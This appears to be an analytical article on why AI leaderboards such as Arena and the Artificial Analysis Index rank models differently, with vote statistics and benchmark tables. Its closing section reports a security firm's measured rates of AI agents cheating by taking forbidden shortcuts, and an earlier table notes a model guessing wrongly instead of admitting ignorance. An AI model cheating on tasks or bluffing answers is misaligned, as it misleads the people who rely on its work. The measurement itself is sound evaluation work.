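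Opus 5.5 does well on every test. Argon and Astra were level on version 4.3 of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index but 7 points apart on version 5, so the comparison between them depends heavily on which tests are included. FrontierCode, which was added in version 5, accounts for 2.4 of those 7 points. Argon scored 25.7% on it and Astra scored 42% (杨, 2026, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*).

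### Why GPT-6 Astra ranks low with voters

The gap between Astra's two ranks remained in November. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026), an article in the French trade magazine Le Monde Informatique, lists Astra as third on the Index and 36th on Arena. Its cheaper sibling, GPT-6.1 Sol, was fourth on the Index and 24th on Arena.

The disagreement is smaller than the ranks suggest. The model in thirtieth place in the week 42 table had 1476 points, so Argon should win about 57% of its battles with a model at that level, and Opus 5.5 about 54%. The gap is still too large to be chance, since Astra's 2,424 coding votes suggest roughly 10,000 votes in all and a margin of error of about ±7 points.

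Different reasoning settings can't explain the difference in Astra's results. Arena's coding ranking, which draws on the same text conversations, lists Astra at "max", the setting Artificial Analysis also used for its Index. Opus 5.5's settings do differ, with "high" in Arena's text ranking and "max" on the Index. The setting matters on the Index, where Opus 5.5 scores 35 at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. On Arena, reasoning added only 6 or 7 points to the older Opus models.

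Easy prompts explain more of the disagreement between Arena and other tests. Astra and Kimi K3 are 2 points apart in Arena's coding ranking, but Astra completes 59% of the tasks on Terminal-Bench and Kimi completes 13%. Terminal-Bench has 66 tasks that a model must carry out on a command line, and an attempt counts only if it passes the tests. A gap that large nearly disappears when people ask for short pieces of code. It also suggests that Arena's coding ranking overstates Kimi's ability.

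Still, easy prompts should only push the models together. They would leave Astra tied with the leaders, whereas voters clearly prefer several other models to it. The preference is also strongest outside programming. Argon leads Astra by 20 points in coding and by about 49 overall. If a quarter of the votes concern programming, Argon's lead in everything else must be roughly

$$\frac{49 - 0.25 \times 20}{0.75} \approx 59 \text{ points}$$

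or a win rate of 58%. This is only a rough figure, because Argon's coding score has a margin of ±17.

Answer length probably explains little of Argon's first place on Arena, because Arena's style control should remove most of the advantage of longer answers. Artificial Analysis reported on 30 September that Argon produced an average of 62,000 tokens per task on the Index, compared with 27,000 for Astra. Those counts include hidden reasoning and come from long assignments, so they are weak evidence of how long each model's chat replies are.

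Tone is harder to rule out. The 2025 study of sentiment found that sentiment had much less influence than length, but it sorted answers only from negative to positive, a scale that can miss whether an answer is friendly, dry, patient or condescending. The cause seems likely to be some trait that OpenAI's models share, because GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-5.5, like Astra, did much worse with voters than on other tests.

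The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index, where the pattern predates GPT-6. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, scored 161.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155.0, and their 90% intervals don't overlap. But Arena's voters ranked Opus 4.6 third in October.

Factual reliability is another candidate. On AA-Omniscience, the test of hard factual questions, Astra knew more than Argon but guessed more often when it didn't know:

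| | Argon | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 50% | 63% |
| Share of the rest answered wrongly | 15% | 51% |
| Wrong, of all questions | about 8% | about 19% |
| No answer, of all questions | about 42% | about 18% |

Voters seem more likely to miss most of Astra's false answers than to mark it down for them, given how often voters missed factual errors in the studies of their judgment. Some may even prefer a confident guess to an admission of ignorance.

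The two rankings probably differ mainly because they test different kinds of work, and partly because Arena voters prefer the way other companies' models answer. Half of the Index is coding and science, and much of that is long tasks that use tools. Few Arena users ask for that kind of work.

Arena's own data support this. In the programming part of the agent ranking, where users judge finished work, Arena ranked GPT-6 Astra fifth and Argon 15th for task completion on 22 November. Arena's visitors approve of Astra's work on programming projects but choose another model's answers to everyday questions, so they don't dislike OpenAI's models in general.

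### Muse Wonder, the opposite case

Muse Wonder was second on Arena in mid-October. It scored 44 points on the Index (Artificial Analysis, *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36*, 2026), 13 fewer than Astra had in October.

Souissi put Muse Wonder eighth on the Index in early November, which would make the disagreement look small. That place almost certainly belongs to Muse Wonder Full, a stronger model that Meta sells only with subscriptions to its coding tool. At least eight models had more than 44 points by then, so plain Muse Wonder could have been ninth at best. *Meta Muse Wonder Full Ties Claude Sonnet 5.5 on AI* (Chen, 2026) reported that Full had scored 56 on version 4.3.

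The plain version of Muse Wonder is slightly ahead of Argon on two of the Index's nine tests taken together, and almost 7 points behind on the other seven, which cover coding, science, general knowledge and long documents. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives Muse Wonder a rating of 1659 on the first of the two, AA-Briefcase, and Argon 1483. On the second, AutomationBench-AA, which tests routine office workflows, Muse Wonder scored about 68% and Argon 78%. With the Index's weights, the two tests give Muse Wonder 12.1 points and Argon 11.3.

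A model that writes good reports but is weaker at programming and physics could easily please Arena's voters. Lucky early votes are unlikely to explain the model's score, because it rose slightly as more votes came in.

The AA-Briefcase results also give some reason to doubt that voters simply reward polish. At its launch, Argon, the voters' favorite, met 65% of the requirements, the highest share Artificial Analysis had recorded. But it was rather bad at making documents look professional, with a presentation rating of only 1308. Argon may still write attractive chat answers, since those need different skills from slides.

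### Google's Android benchmark

Google tests whether models can build and modify Android apps. The test's 11 November edition, in Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* (2026), has 30 tasks, such as adding a video player to a news app or moving part of the messaging app Signal to a newer design system. Models attempt most tasks five times, and an attempt passes only if the whole change works.

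| Model | Pass rate | 95% interval | Average completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 37.3% | 22.0–52.0 | 85.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 28.0% | 13.3–42.0 | 82.2% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 21.3% | 10.0–33.3 | 81.8% |
| Muse Wonder (max) | 13.3% | 4.7–22.7 | 74.6% |
| Kimi K3 (max) | 12.0% | 3.3–22.0 | 72.8% |

The order matches version 5 of the Index, with Astra above Argon and Muse Wonder well below both. Argon was ninth of 17 models, so Google's test doesn't obviously favor its own model. Each of the five models in the table ran in its maker's coding program, such as Claude Code or Codex, so the results partly reflect those programs.

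The intervals are very wide. Argon passed 21.3% of about 150 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the margin would be around ±7 points, but the published interval is closer to ±12 because attempts at the same task tend to end the same way. Opus 5.5, for example, failed all five attempts at 15 of the 30 tasks and passed all five at eight. Adding tasks would therefore narrow the interval much more than running each task more often. Halving it would take about 120 tasks.

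By the difference test, Opus 5.5 is measurably ahead of Muse Wonder and Kimi K3. It leads Argon by 16 points, but the margin of error on that lead is 19 points, so the two are tied. Argon is tied with all four of the other models.

That test is too strict here because every model gets the same tasks. Comparing Opus 5.5 with Astra task by task reduces the margin of error on the gap between them from about 21 points to 15. Opus leads by 9, so they are still statistically tied. They had identical results on 16 of the 30 tasks, usually because neither ever passed.

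The last column shows how strict the pass mark is. Astra completed an average of 99% of one app conversion but failed every attempt. Astra passes more often than Argon, though their average completion is almost the same. The missing 1% would matter to a company releasing the app, even if someone trying both models in a chat window would hardly notice it.

### Correlations between Arena and other tests

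Older studies found that Arena's rankings closely matched those of some other tests. Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) built *MixEval* from existing questions with known answers, choosing those most like what people ask online. Its ranking of models had a correlation of 0.96 with Arena's, where 1 means the same order. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), a language model judges the answers, and correcting for their length raised the test's correlation with Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

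The *MixEval* result fits the explanation for Astra's low rank. Questions with right and wrong answers can reproduce Arena's rankings if they are the kind Arena's visitors ask.

Such high correlations come from comparing very good models with quite weak ones, and they say little about the top of the list. If two tests have a correlation of $r$ across all models, the correlation within a narrower group is about

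$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + r^2u^2}}$$

where $u$ is the group's spread as a fraction of the full spread. With $r = 0.96$ and a fifth of the spread, it falls to 0.57.

Eight recent models have both an Epoch AI score and an Arena score from IT Home's autumn editions:

| Model | Epoch AI | Arena overall |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 1504 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 1493 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 157.7 | 1482 |
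| Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 1488 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 1480 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 155.9 | 1501 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.0 | 1504 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 154.4 | 1476 |

The rank correlation between the Arena scores and the test results is only about 0.3. With so few models, the true figure could be anywhere from −0.5 to 0.8. The Arena scores also come from slightly different weeks. Most of the disagreement comes from Opus 4.6 and 4.7, which voters like far more than their test results would suggest. Without those two models, the two rankings would be nearly the same.

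### Cheating on tasks

None of these scores shows how a model behaves when it can take a forbidden shortcut. In early December, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for AI agents across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026):

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
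| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash was eighth overall on Arena in week 42 with 1497 points. Fable 5.2 had 1502 in late November, so voters would split almost evenly between the two. But Flash cheated about 15 times as often as Fable. Voters could hardly notice this in a chat comparison, because they see two answers and no work with tools. Arena's Alignment Index covers agents' conduct, but its results don't affect the overall ranking.
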